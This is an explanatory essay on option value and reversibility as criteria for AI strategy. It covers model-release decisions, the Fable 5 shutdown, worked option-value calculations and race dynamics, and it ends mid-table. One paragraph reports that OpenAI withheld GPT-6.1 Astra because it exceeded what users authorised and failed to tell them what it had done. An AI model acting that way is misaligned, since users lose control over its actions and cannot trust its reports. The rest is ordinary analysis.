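# Option value and reversibility as criteria for choosing AI strategies

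## What it means to keep options open

Option value is the extra worth of keeping a choice open so that it can be made later with better information. Reversibility is the degree to which an action's effects fade by themselves or can be undone by a particular party at a given cost. Economists developed both ideas to analyze decisions about land, parks and factories. People who debate AI strategy have since adopted them as criteria, usually as a rule that, under deep uncertainty, one should prefer actions that can be undone and that leave later decision-makers more choices.

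A developer can withdraw an AI model after release if customers reach it through servers that the developer or its partners run. On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 this way, through its own servers and those of its cloud partners. Three days later the US government, which had learned of a way round the model's safeguards, barred foreign nationals from using it. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 that Friday afternoon, according to the company statement reproduced in Willison (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everybody, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts. On 1 July it switched the model back on with a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

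Suppose Anthropic had instead published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces and that anyone with suitable computers can run. No letter would have had that effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment involving over 100 experts, states that once the public can download a model, nobody can roll back all the copies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) likewise says there is "no undo button". Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual misusers, but a determined person will find a copy that somebody has stored or posted elsewhere. Open weights are also harder to repair, because the host of a served model can fix it for every user at once, while the publisher of open weights can only offer a fix and hope that people install it.

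Even serving a model without publishing its weights is only mostly reversible. Switching Fable 5 off after three days of service did not take back any code it had written for users. If someone stole a closed model's weights, its owner would be in much the same position as a company that had published them, though the *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025.

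### Options and what they are worth

An option here is an action that a decision-maker can still take later but does not have to. A company that keeps its model's weights private today can still publish them next year, but once it publishes them it cannot make them private again. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (Schubert and Garfinkel, 2017) uses the image of a white cloth, which its owner can dye black any day but can make white again only with far more work. The paper defines option value as the expected value of having a choice available, and borrows an example from economics: people who are unsure whether they will ever visit Sequoia National Park may still sensibly support a tax for its upkeep, because they might want to go some day.

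Part of the value of keeping options open comes from expecting to learn something before taking an irreversible step. Economists call this part quasi-option value. According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather new information.

The need for new information weakens the case for the rule in its popular form. Schubert and Garfinkel point out that reversibility has no value to someone who already knows how valuable each course of action is. It also has no value to someone who will never find out. The argument about AI usually assumes "deep uncertainty", but uncertainty that never lifts gives no reason to wait. The rule is strongest when people are very unsure now and will be much less unsure before they have to decide. Even then it is only one consideration, since an irreversible step may have a high enough expected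 value to be right anyway.

Schubert and Garfinkel also give reversibility an exact definition. If a decision moves the world from state A to state B, its reversibility is one divided by the direct cost of getting back to A. If getting back is impossible, the cost is infinite and the reversibility is zero. "Direct cost" means the cost of the switch itself. For a park that has been built over, it includes demolishing the buildings, replanting the trees and bringing in animals, but not the tax revenue lost when businesses have to leave. The definition makes unlike decisions comparable, but it covers only the effort of going back, and many effects shrink without any effort.

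### Reversibility as a matter of degree

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (MichaelA, 2023) is most useful in addressing that gap. The post, which its author describes as quickly written, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Every action is irreversible in the trivial sense that it will always have happened. The important question is how much of its effect would remain if the people responsible came to regret it and changed their behaviour.

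That difference can shrink because the effects wash out. MichaelA imagines a group that draws politicians' attention to some issue. It thinks this is 60% likely to be a good idea, 20% likely to make no difference and 20% likely to be a mistake. The group later concludes that it was a mistake and stops. Other business may then push the issue off the politicians' agenda. Or the issue may stay on the agenda but would have reached it by then anyway, so the group only brought it forward by a year or two. The group could also actively try to reverse the effect by going back to the people it had persuaded and explaining its change of mind. MichaelA expects this to matter less than washing out, because the examples that came to mind seemed either hard to carry out or slightly disreputable. That impression is about advocacy and does not apply to everything. In June 2026, for example, Fable 5 stopped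 because somebody turned it off, not because anything washed out.

Publishing a model's weights permanently puts copies into circulation, but the consequences are only partly irreversible because the difference those copies make might fade. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. If another developer would have published an equally capable model ten months later, the first release changed what people could do for about ten months. Harm done in those months can't be undone, and the same report warns that a series of releases, each adding only a little risk, can together add a lot.

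How far waiting keeps an option open is also a matter of degree. MichaelA thinks that putting off a good action very often loses significant value. For example, a group that starts recruiting people to work on a problem later gets fewer working years out of them before it is too late to help. Sometimes delay loses the whole opportunity, because the action was possible only for a limited time. Delay can be better than acting now only if the decision-maker expects to know more later or expects the action to become more worthwhile. MichaelA believes that people usually learn something by waiting, though how much varies a great deal, and that actions more often lose value with time than gain it. If the decision-maker expects neither improvement and the action looks good, MichaelA advises acting now.

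Recent delays at AI companies fit this scheme fairly well. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. Nearly two months later it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). By then the company had a different product to release, so its available action had changed as well as its information. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic postponed the early training of its next model from November to January. The company meant to use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and to set up computing systems that protect weights better against theft. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called its launch delays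 costly. Six idle weeks would have cost about as much and achieved very little, so the benefit of such a delay depends on what people do with the time.

Between acting and waiting, it is often possible to try a smaller or more easily reversed version first. AI developers can do this by widening access to a model in stages. A company can let people use a model only inside its own application, then let other firms' software send requests to it, then let customers adjust it for their own purposes, and only then, if at all, let anyone download the weights. The company can reverse every stage except the last, so it can use what it learns from the earlier stages to decide whether to release the weights. Schubert and Garfinkel argue more generally that, other things equal, the harder a decision is to reverse, the more research and trials it warrants beforehand.

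### Where the rule comes from

The idea began in 1964, when the economist Burton Weisbrod observed that people may be willing to pay to preserve a park even if they are unlikely ever to visit it. Ten years later Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, argued that when building on a piece of land is irreversible and people will learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has additional value because of the chance to learn, even for a planner who does not mind risk. Investment theorists applied similar reasoning to firms. In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treated the ability to postpone building a factory as an asset that the firm gives up when it builds. Here the spending is irreversible, and the OECD makes the same point about fishing fleets, whose owners can do little with the boats except fish. Writers on existential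 risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects, then extended the argument to the whole species, reasoning that humanity can reconsider its course only if it survives.

A firm that postpones building a factory will make the decision itself next year, with the same interests and better information. But when a government or a generation postpones a decision, someone else, perhaps with different interests, will hold the option by the time it matters.

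### Whether anyone can undo it, who can, and whether they will want to

People who call an action "reversible" often treat these questions as one, though their answers can differ. The examples so far have mostly concerned whether anyone can undo the action at all. Even when someone can, it matters a great deal who that person is.

In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic ran the service but could not lawfully restore it to foreign users until the government lifted the order. Anthropic plainly thought the danger was slight. It reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one attack demonstration that had caused concern, though it had an obvious interest in that result. It still had to wait. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a "fragile truce". Customers, who had lost the model overnight,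 could do nothing to restore it. An act can therefore be easy to reverse for the party that took it, even when everyone who bears the consequences has no power to reverse it.

Once a model's weights are openly released, no single party can undo the release. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press argues that the US could enforce a ban on a dangerous open-weight model through hosting sites and cloud companies, and that the ban would deter ordinary businesses. But it could not easily reach facilities and users abroad, so the article concludes that the remedy has to include cooperation with China. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern, because the risks cross borders irreversibly after release.

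Each developer can decide on its own to publish a model. Schubert and Garfinkel connect hard-to-reverse decisions with what Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the one most optimistic about the action in effect decides for everyone. If, for example, ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that a dangerous model was safe to publish, the chance that at least one would publish it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that members of such a group deliberate together or defer to one another before anyone acts, but competition between companies makes this harder to arrange.

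Whether an actor uses an option also depends on motive. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to a coding tool that Elon Musk's company SpaceX had bought, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed a cutoff of 12 November, extended access past that date, and signed a new agreement with stronger protections in early December. OpenAI could have cut off the supply throughout, but the terms on offer changed whether it wanted to.

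*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that the worst futures are those whose inhabitants lack the power or the inclination to end them. It therefore disputes the claim that humanity should avoid extinction partly because survivors could still choose it later if the future turned out badly. The essay quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect most future harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, and such agents would make worse decisions than people today. It also quotes Lukas Gloor, who notes that if wise and careful altruists are going to be in charge, most bad futures will already have been averted.

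This argument rests on what seems plausible about a distant future, and nobody has measured the probabilities in it. One commenter also complained that the essay is narrower than its title, since it considers option value only in relation to extinction. Gloor grants that later generations will know more and that this counts for something. But the central observation still holds on a smaller scale. Keeping an option open means leaving it to someone, and its value is limited by that person's knowledge, power and intentions. Lock-in is the extreme case. It is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before, and later people may have lost the power to change course, the wish to do so, or both.

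### Who makes the choices

Most decisions about advanced AI begin with a few companies, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to models they keep on servers, while DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France are known for publishing model weights. Developers choose what to train, when to release it, how much access to give, and whether to pause training or deployment of some class of systems for a time. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when publishing weights is acceptable. A company can publish a model after minimal evaluation even if another company would consider it too dangerous to publish.

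Governments can restrict exports of models and the chips that run them, require tests and reports, or write binding law, as the European Union did with its AI Act. They can also build up their own expertise so they can regulate later. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for instance, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June repair. Some government actions are easy to undo. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order, which had set safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI.

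States also negotiate with one another over AI, so far with modest results. The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 ended in a declaration with 64 signatories, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, and the summit produced no joint approach to the safety of advanced AI. Governments that wanted to go further would have to decide whether to jointly limit some kinds of development, whether to pool the work in a single project, and how easily a party could later revise the terms or leave.

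## How the value of waiting is calculated

Economists calculate option value as the difference between the best result the decision-maker can expect if it can also wait and the best it can expect if it must act now or never. In small cases the arithmetic is easy to do by hand, and the hard part is usually finding the numbers to use.

### The widget factory

The standard example comes from Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book. A firm can build a factory for $1,600 that will make one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and then stay there forever. The interest rate is 10%, so a permanent income of $200 a year starting next year is worth $2,000 today.

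If the firm builds now, it sells one widget at once and can expect an average price of 200 ever after:

−1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = 600

Business students learn to accept any project whose expected income, discounted to today, exceeds its cost. By that rule the firm should build. But suppose it waits a year and builds only if the price goes up. Half the time it pays 1,600 for a factory worth 3,300, and the other half it does nothing:

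0.5 × (3,300 − 1,600) / 1.1 ≈ 773

The option value is 173, the amount by which waiting is worth more than building now. The lecture notes *Financial Engineering in Energy Markets* also express this advantage as a price. A firm that can choose to build now or next year could pay 1,980 for the factory and be no worse off than a firm that must build now at 1,600.

By waiting, the firm loses the 200 it would have earned this year but gains 145.45 because it pays for the factory a year later, so the delay costs it 54.55. But waiting also lets it avoid building in the bad case, where it would have spent 1,600 on a factory worth 1,100. Half of that 500 loss, discounted by a year, is 227.27. Subtracting the 54.55 leaves about 173, the value of waiting.

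This sum does not depend on how high the price goes in the good case. If the high price were 400 instead of 300, building now would be worth 1,100 and waiting 1,273, and the gap would still be 173. A larger payoff makes the project more valuable but not more urgent, as long as a year's delay loses the same amount. Someone who argues that the benefits of AI are too large to postpone therefore also has to argue that postponement would lose a large share of them.

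Sometimes the firm should build at once. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, used an earlier version of the problem with the prices and the cost halved, so that building now was worth 300 and waiting 386. He found that if the factory costs less than 642 instead of 800, the income lost by waiting outweighs the loss the firm might avoid. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, had already given the general rule that a firm should invest only when it would lose more by deferring the project than it would gain from the information that would arrive in the meantime.

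This assumes, as Pindyck notes, that the investment is irreversible and that the firm can still make it later. If the firm can't wait, for example because a lease is about to expire, the ordinary rule applies again.

### What the chance to learn is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, addressed another economist's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain effects as certain. They and Claude Henry identified quasi-option value, which is the value of waiting and learning minus the value of waiting without learning.

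In the widget case, if the firm commits today to building next year whatever the price, its plan is worth 600/1.1, or 545.45. Waiting to learn the price before deciding is worth 772.73. The quasi-option value is the difference between the two, 227.27, which equals the loss the firm avoids by not building when the price falls.

Quasi-option value is supposed to be part of option value, so it looks odd that 227 is more than 173. The reason is that quasi-option value leaves out the 54.55 that the delay costs. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) sets the two definitions side by side:

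- Dixit-Pindyck option value = the better of acting now and waiting to learn, minus the better of acting now and never acting
- quasi-option value = waiting to learn, minus waiting without learning

The Dixit-Pindyck value is zero whenever acting at once is best, so a positive value means the decision-maker should wait. Quasi-option value can be positive even when the decision-maker should act now. If the widget factory cost 1,200, building now would be worth 1,000 and waiting to learn about 955, so the firm should build, yet the quasi-option value would still be about 45. Someone who shows that delay has quasi-option value has shown only that there is something to learn, and still has to compare that value with what would be lost by delaying. The 2015 paper recommends the Dixit-Pindyck value for applied work.

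For an all-or-nothing choice, the prospect of learning never strengthens the case for committing. Epstein (1980) proves this in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. Someone who has committed can't use later news, so the expected value of committing is the same however much news is coming. The value of holding back cannot fall when more news is coming, so if holding back was best with little news on the way, it is still best with more. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, overstate the 1974 results when they summarise them as showing that, for an all-or-nothing choice with uncertain benefits, a decision-maker who can learn will delay an irreversible investment even if waiting is costly. The factory at 1,200 is a counterexample, because the cost of waiting there is too high to justify delay.

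### When expecting to learn favours commitment

Most decisions are about how much to do. Epstein considers a planner who can pave some farmland for highways now and more later, but can never turn highway back into farmland. Between the two decisions, the planner learns something about how useful farmland and highways will be. In this case the intuitive answer is correct, and the more the planner expects to learn, the more farmland they should keep.

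Epstein's general theorem explains why the prospect of better information makes a planner value an extra acre of farmland more, and why it can have the opposite effect on other choices. The extra acre is worth nothing if the planner later wants more highway, because the planner will pave it anyway. If the planner later wants farmland, the acre's value rises linearly with the strength of the evidence. A graph of the acre's value against the planner's later beliefs is therefore flat at zero and then slopes upward, which makes it convex. Better information spreads those possible beliefs further apart without changing their average, and spreading out the inputs of a convex function raises its average output, so the acre is worth more when better information is coming. If the corresponding graph for another choice is concave, better information makes the decision-maker choose less of it. If the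 graph is neither convex nor concave, the effect depends on the particular information.

Epstein finds two ordinary cases in which the simple rule does not always hold. A saver who will soon learn more about her investments may spend more this year, even though she can't get back money she has spent. Better information will help her invest her savings more successfully, and if she wants a steady standard of living, she may enjoy some of that gain now. Similarly, a firm that must buy machines before it learns the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards, may buy either more or fewer machines because it expects to learn the price. If workers can easily do the machines' job, the firm buys fewer machines and adjusts by hiring. If they can't, extra workers are not much use without machines, so the firm may buy more machines to be able to respond to the price.

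Narain and colleagues think economists have made too much of these exceptions. They define the most flexible choice as the one that leaves the most room for later decisions, which need not be the smallest commitment. Under that definition, the rule applies to the firm too. They accept two real exceptions but call them special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* links failure of the rule to a strong unwillingness to shift consumption from one period to another.

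The firm's case seems more relevant to AI. A developer that expects to find out next year whether its model is dangerous may have good reason to spend heavily this year on monitoring equipment and staff. It can't recover that money, but without the equipment and staff it might learn of the danger and be unable to respond.

### An invented release decision

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a developer has trained a model and is deciding whether to publish the weights. Publication brings a gain of 100 units if the model is safe and a loss of 300 units if it is dangerous. The developer estimates the chance of danger at 0.2. Waiting a year reduces both the gain and the loss by 15%, perhaps because other companies will have published similar models by then. Never publishing is worth zero.

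| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | 20 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then publish | 0.8 × 85 − 0.2 × 255 | 17 |
| Wait a year, run a perfect test, publish only if the model is safe | 0.8 × 85 | 68 |

The Dixit-Pindyck option value is 68 − 20 = 48. The quasi-option value is 68 − 17 = 51, which equals the expected loss the test lets the developer avoid.

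In this case, even a very poor test would justify waiting. If the test catches a share *d* of dangerous models and never fails a safe one, waiting is worth 17 + 51*d*. That exceeds the value of publishing now, which is 20, once *d* is above 3/51, or about 6%. A developer should therefore wait even for a test that misses 93 of every 100 dangerous models. Such a weak test is enough because waiting without a test is worth 17, only 3 less than publishing now.

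Under less favorable assumptions, the test has to catch more dangerous models to justify waiting. If it also wrongly fails a tenth of safe models, it has to catch about 19% of dangerous ones. If a year's delay destroys half the value instead of 15%, a test without false alarms has to catch a third. With a perfect test, waiting remains the better choice until delay destroys three quarters of the value. Under these numbers, waiting can still be the better choice with a bad test or a large loss from delay, but not with an extreme case of both.

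### Making the release reversible

Now suppose that the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through its servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer notices and cuts off access before anyone does serious harm, at a cost of 40 in refunds and broken contracts. Acting now is then worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 40 = 72

and this beats waiting for even a perfect test, at 68. The developer still finds out whether the model is dangerous, but it doesn't lose a year of benefits while doing so.

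The lower the cost of withdrawal, the more reversible the release. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* also represents reversibility with a single adjustable number. It reports that, for investments that could wait, economists have recommended the ordinary rule of accepting any project with a positive net value only when the investment is reversible. In the release case, serving the model now is worth 80 − 0.2*w*, where *w* is the cost of withdrawal. If *w* is 300, withdrawal is as bad as the harm it prevents, and the value falls to 20, the same as publishing the weights. Serving the model now beats the perfect test if withdrawal costs less than 60.

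The value of serving the model depends heavily on cutting off access before the harm happens. If the developer manages this for only a share *s* of dangerous models and suffers the full loss of 300 otherwise, serving the model is worth 20 + 52*s*, which beats a perfect test only if *s* is above 92%. That comparison is rather unfair to monitoring, because it assumes that testing is perfect and monitoring is not. If both catch the same share of dangerous models, serving the model now is better whatever that share is. People who accept these numbers and still disagree about an early release on servers probably disagree about whether laboratory testers or monitors watching real use are more likely to spot the danger in time.

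The calculation also counts the full gain of 100 for the served model. Some people need open weights to run a model on their own machines or alter it, and access through a server gives them little. If the served model brought a gain of less than 95, waiting for the perfect test and then publishing would be better.

### When only use reveals the danger

The calculation so far assumes that information arrives whatever the decision-maker does. Epstein makes this assumption explicit, saying that news comes "automatically with the passage of time". This is true of widget prices, but it may not be true of an AI model's dangers, because some of them might appear only when many people try things that no tester thought of. If the hypothetical developer can learn nothing without users, an idle year is worth 17 and publishing the weights at once is worth 20, so waiting is no longer the better choice.

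A small trial can restore the value of waiting. Suppose the developer gives the model to a few outside users under contract for a year, and the trial costs 10 and reveals any danger without causing serious harm. The plan is then worth 68 − 10 = 58. The two option values are the most a developer should spend on such a trial, 48 if it would otherwise publish now and 51 if it would otherwise sit idle.

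*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company deciding whether to adopt AI in its own work. The company can deploy a system fully today, run a pilot, or wait. Full deployment earns money at once, but the company can't recover what it spends on today's technology and captures only part of later improvements. Waiting costs nothing, but the company learns nothing from it. A pilot costs a little and earns nothing directly, but it makes the company better at using AI by the time it decides next year whether to deploy. A pilot therefore beats waiting only if the expected gain from that extra skill exceeds the pilot's cost.

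In one of Tewari's examples, a full deployment costs 2, a pilot costs 0.12, and a deployed system captures a fifth of later progress. The pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate deployment −0.098. The pilot could cost as much as 0.22 and still be better than waiting. But if the company learned nothing from the pilot that it could use in the later decision, the pilot would be worth about −0.11, and waiting would be better. The ranking also depends on how easily the company can upgrade. If the deployed system captures four fifths of later progress, immediate deployment is worth 0.358, well above the other two options.

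In this model, more uncertainty about future AI raises the value of both waiting and piloting, while the value of immediate deployment depends only on average progress. So the company can't choose between waiting and piloting based on uncertainty alone. Tewari notes that the numbers are illustrative. He works for a firm that invests in AI and may profit from the advice. He also leaves out competitors and assumes the company knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot.

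Applying the model to the release of a dangerous AI system requires the extra assumption that a trial has a limited downside. Tewari's company can abandon a pilot and lose only what it spent on it. The downside of an AI trial is limited only if users never hold the weights, so that the developer can end the trial, and nothing they do with the system during the trial is itself a disaster.

### Probabilities nobody can defend

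Pindyck shows that the widget firm can value its option using market prices, as is done with financial options. In his version, with the prices halved, the firm combines its option to build with a short sale of 8.5 widgets. Next year the combination will be worth −425 whether the price rises or falls. Because it carries no risk, it must earn the same 10% as any other safe asset, which means the option is worth 386, the same figure he got by the direct method. This method isn't available for decisions about AI, because nobody trades an asset whose price depends on whether a particular AI model is dangerous. The developer has to estimate the probability itself, usually without a long record of similar releases to base it on.

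The answer depends heavily on that probability. In the invented case, if *p* is the chance of danger, publishing now is worth 100 − 400*p* and waiting for a perfect test is worth 85 − 85*p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 4.8%, so someone who puts the danger at 2% should publish (92 against 83), while someone who puts it at 10% should wait (77 against 60). Sensible people looking at the same model might arrive at either estimate, and a developer eager to publish can easily persuade itself of the lower one.

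Instead of estimating the probability of danger, the developer can often learn more by working out the threshold and asking whether anyone could reasonably be confident that the probability is below it. With a test that catches only half of dangerous models, the threshold is 8%. This approach works when the estimates people are prepared to defend all fall on the same side of the threshold. It helps less when people also disagree about the size of the loss. If the loss were 3,000 instead of 300, the threshold for a perfect test would drop from 4.8% to about 0.5%, and estimates of the loss from harms on the scale of human extinction differ by far more than a factor of ten.

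### When better information does harm

All these calculations assume that a decision-maker is never worse off for knowing more. This is safe enough for someone acting alone, who can ignore a test result, but it can fail when other people react to the news. Suppose lenders will keep funding a company as long as they think it at least 70% likely to be sound, and they currently think it 75% likely. If they hear nothing, the company survives. If an auditor's report will move their estimate to either 95% or 55%, with equal probability, there is a 50% chance that they will pull out and the company will close for good. Had their estimate started at 65%, the same kind of report would have improved the company's chances, because without it the lenders would have left.

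Kirk (2026), in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, argues that in many settings where failure is permanent, more precise information leaves people worse off. Kirk assumes that a collapsed system never benefits anyone again, and that the players' own reactions can trigger the collapse when their shared belief crosses a threshold. The players all rely on the same public source of information and cannot privately learn more. A more precise source moves their beliefs further, so they cross the threshold more often. Kirk concludes that the players would choose a less precise source if they could, and applies the argument to cases including loan defaults and revolts against a colonial power.

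The lenders' case shows that the mechanism is real, but Kirk's general result looks doubtful because his preprint appears to have the wrong sign in two places. In his main example, he says the chance of a false alarm in the good state rises to certainty as signals become more precise, but under his own formula it falls to zero. His proof also requires the chance of survival to curve in a particular direction around the critical belief, and his inequality gives the opposite curve. The preprint is more safely read as an illustration of how information might do harm than as proof that it usually does when failure is irreversible.

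Kirk's assumptions don't describe a developer that tests a model privately and then decides whether to publish it, but they come closer if the result is public and competitors respond to it. News that a dangerous capability is easy to develop could start a rush to build it. If nobody could stop the rush, a vaguer announcement would have been safer. The developer could still run the test and keep the details from its competitors.

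## When waiting loses the chance to act

In the release example, a developer that waited a year for a perfect test was certain to still be able to publish afterwards, though the delay reduced the gain by 15%. Now suppose there is a probability *h* that the developer loses this option during the year, perhaps because customers settle on a rival's model.

If a lost choice is worth zero, waiting is worth 68 × (1 − *h*), which is more than the 20 from publishing now while *h* is below 48/68, or about 71%. But losing the choice can be worse than getting nothing. If a careless rival acts first and does 60 units of harm that an earlier release would have prevented, waiting is worth 68 − 128*h* and is better only while *h* is below 37.5%. With a test that catches only half of dangerous models, the two limits fall to about 53% and 22%.

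These limits depend heavily on the assumed 20% chance that the model is dangerous. At 10%, the limit of 71% drops to 22%. At 5%, publishing now is worth 80 and waiting 80.75, so a 1% risk of losing the choice is enough to make publishing now better. The risk of losing the choice therefore matters most to people who already think the action is probably safe. This risk also grows with the length of the wait. At 20% a year, the chance of losing the choice within three years is 49%.

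*Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a survey of the economics, describes two simple ways to model the arrival of competitors. If a firm can foresee their arrival, it can treat the effect as a steady cost of waiting, like the 15% in the release example. If they arrive at random, the firm faces a sudden drop in profit, like *h*. Both models give the firm a reason to invest earlier. Neither explains why competitors enter when they do, and competitors may be basing that decision on what they see the waiting firm do.

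### Rivals

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies firms deciding when to adopt a new technology, where each can gain by moving before the others. An invented case with two firms shows how this incentive eliminates the value of waiting. The value of going first rises steadily from 10 after one year to 30 after two and 50 after three, then stays at 50. Going second is always worth 30.

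A firm that was sure of going first would wait three years. But if its rival plans to move then, the firm does better to move a week earlier and collect nearly 50 instead of 30. The rival expects this, so it plans to move a week before that. Each keeps choosing an earlier date than the other until they reach the end of year two, when going first is worth no more than going second. The leader therefore gets 20 units less than it would have if it could have safely waited. Fudenberg and Tirole show that the threat of preemption equalises the two firms' profits, though this result does not always hold in markets with more firms.

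They also found that if the gain from moving first is small enough, both firms can adopt late. In the invented case, suppose each firm would earn 55 if both waited and adopted together in year four. Neither would then want to adopt first and earn 50. But each has to trust the other to wait, because a firm that waits while its rival adopts first earns only 30.

Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, found that competition "drastically erodes" the value of waiting. In standard models, which ignore competitors, a firm should invest only when a project is worth much more than it costs. In Grenadier's model, competing firms invest when it is worth barely more. In the release example, a developer with no rivals and a perfect test on the way should publish at once only if the chance of danger is below 4.8%. If competition pushed it to publish whenever it expected to break even, it would publish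 at any chance up to 25%. If it also bore only a third of the harm, with the public bearing the rest, it would publish at any chance up to 50%. Grenadier modelled firms competing over output, so these figures illustrate the direction of the effect but don't predict its size.

Competition does not always make firms rush. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* models two firms in a growing market and finds that, when demand is volatile enough, both wait and adopt together at the date that is best for society. If a latecomer can copy the leader cheaply, each firm may even wait for the other to go first. Anyone who argues that AI developers can't wait because they are in a race therefore also has to say what a developer would lose by coming second. In a race, *h* also depends on what each developer expects the others to do, so if developers could credibly promise to wait,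 they would lower it for one another.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Even without rivals, a society that waits to learn what a technology does may lose the chance to change it. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, nobody can predict a technology's social consequences. By the time people discover the bad ones, the technology is part of the economy and "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution it would cause.

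The obstacles to acting later are partly political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a technology gathers supporters with an interest in keeping it. It also cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on how political pressure favours optimistic estimates when nobody knows how much fishing a stock can bear. A regulator that waits for better information may therefore face more pressure to misread it when it arrives.

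Knowledge and cost both change gradually, so there may be a reasonable time to act between too early and too late, even though the dilemma, taken literally, rules this out. Suppose the right change to a technology would prevent 100 units of harm and any other change would prevent none. Regulators have a 30% chance of picking the right one now, 60% next year, 80% in two years and 90% in three. Meanwhile, the cost of making a change doubles each year, from 5 units to 10, 20 and 40. Subtracting the cost from the expected harm prevented gives 25 now, 50 next year, 60 in two years and 50 in three. The best time to act is therefore in two years, even though regulators would still have a 20% chance of being wrong and the change would cost four times as much as now.

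Since 1980, regulators have controlled new technologies better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that they have done well when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way. A factory process may be new, but chemists already understand the pollutants it gives off. Even then, control usually came late. Countries began to clean up cars only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. The article counts this as a success only if nature doesn't collapse suddenly or change irreversibly in the meantime.

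Nuclear power and aviation were harder to understand in advance but easier to control, because a fairly small number of competent organisations run reactors and aircraft, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. Regulators have struggled more with newly discovered kinds of harm, harms that depend on how people respond, and capabilities that are widespread and loosely defined.

AI seems to have features of both the easy and the hard cases. A few companies train the largest models in a limited number of data centres, so training somewhat resembles nuclear power. But millions of people use the models for purposes nobody listed in advance. If the comparison holds, governments may be able to control training long after they have lost much of their control over use.

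### Agreements that depend on not knowing

Learning more can also rule out a deal that would have benefited both sides. A householder and an insurer can both gain from a policy while neither knows whether lightning will strike the house, but once it has struck, it is too late to make the deal. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, applies this reasoning to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI dramatically speeds up research, including research on AI itself. Forethought argues that some deals are possible only while the parties are still uncertain, so they must make them before they learn more. This is a reply to the common view that humanity should put off binding decisions about such a period until it knows more.

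One of its examples has two parties and two equally likely futures. In one future A has 100 units of resources and B has 25, and in the other the amounts are reversed. Both parties dislike risk, so they are assumed to value resources at their square root, which makes 100 units worth 10 and 25 units worth 5. Without a deal, each has an expected value of 7.5. If they agree to split the total of 125 equally whatever happens, each is certain to get 62.5 units, worth about 7.91, so both should sign.

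Once both sides learn that A is ahead, A refuses to share, because sharing would reduce its payoff from 10 to 7.91. A would reject an equal split even before then if it thought its chance of leading was above about 58%, although a split in A's favour could still be acceptable to both sides.

Forethought's main case is a deal between the United States and China. Without one, either country will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it can take almost all future resources for itself. The winner gets 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each country cares about orders of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units in place of the gamble. That leaves a surplus of 9,800 for them to divide, and the surplus shrinks as the odds become more lopsided:

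| Chance that the US wins without a deal | Surplus from a deal |
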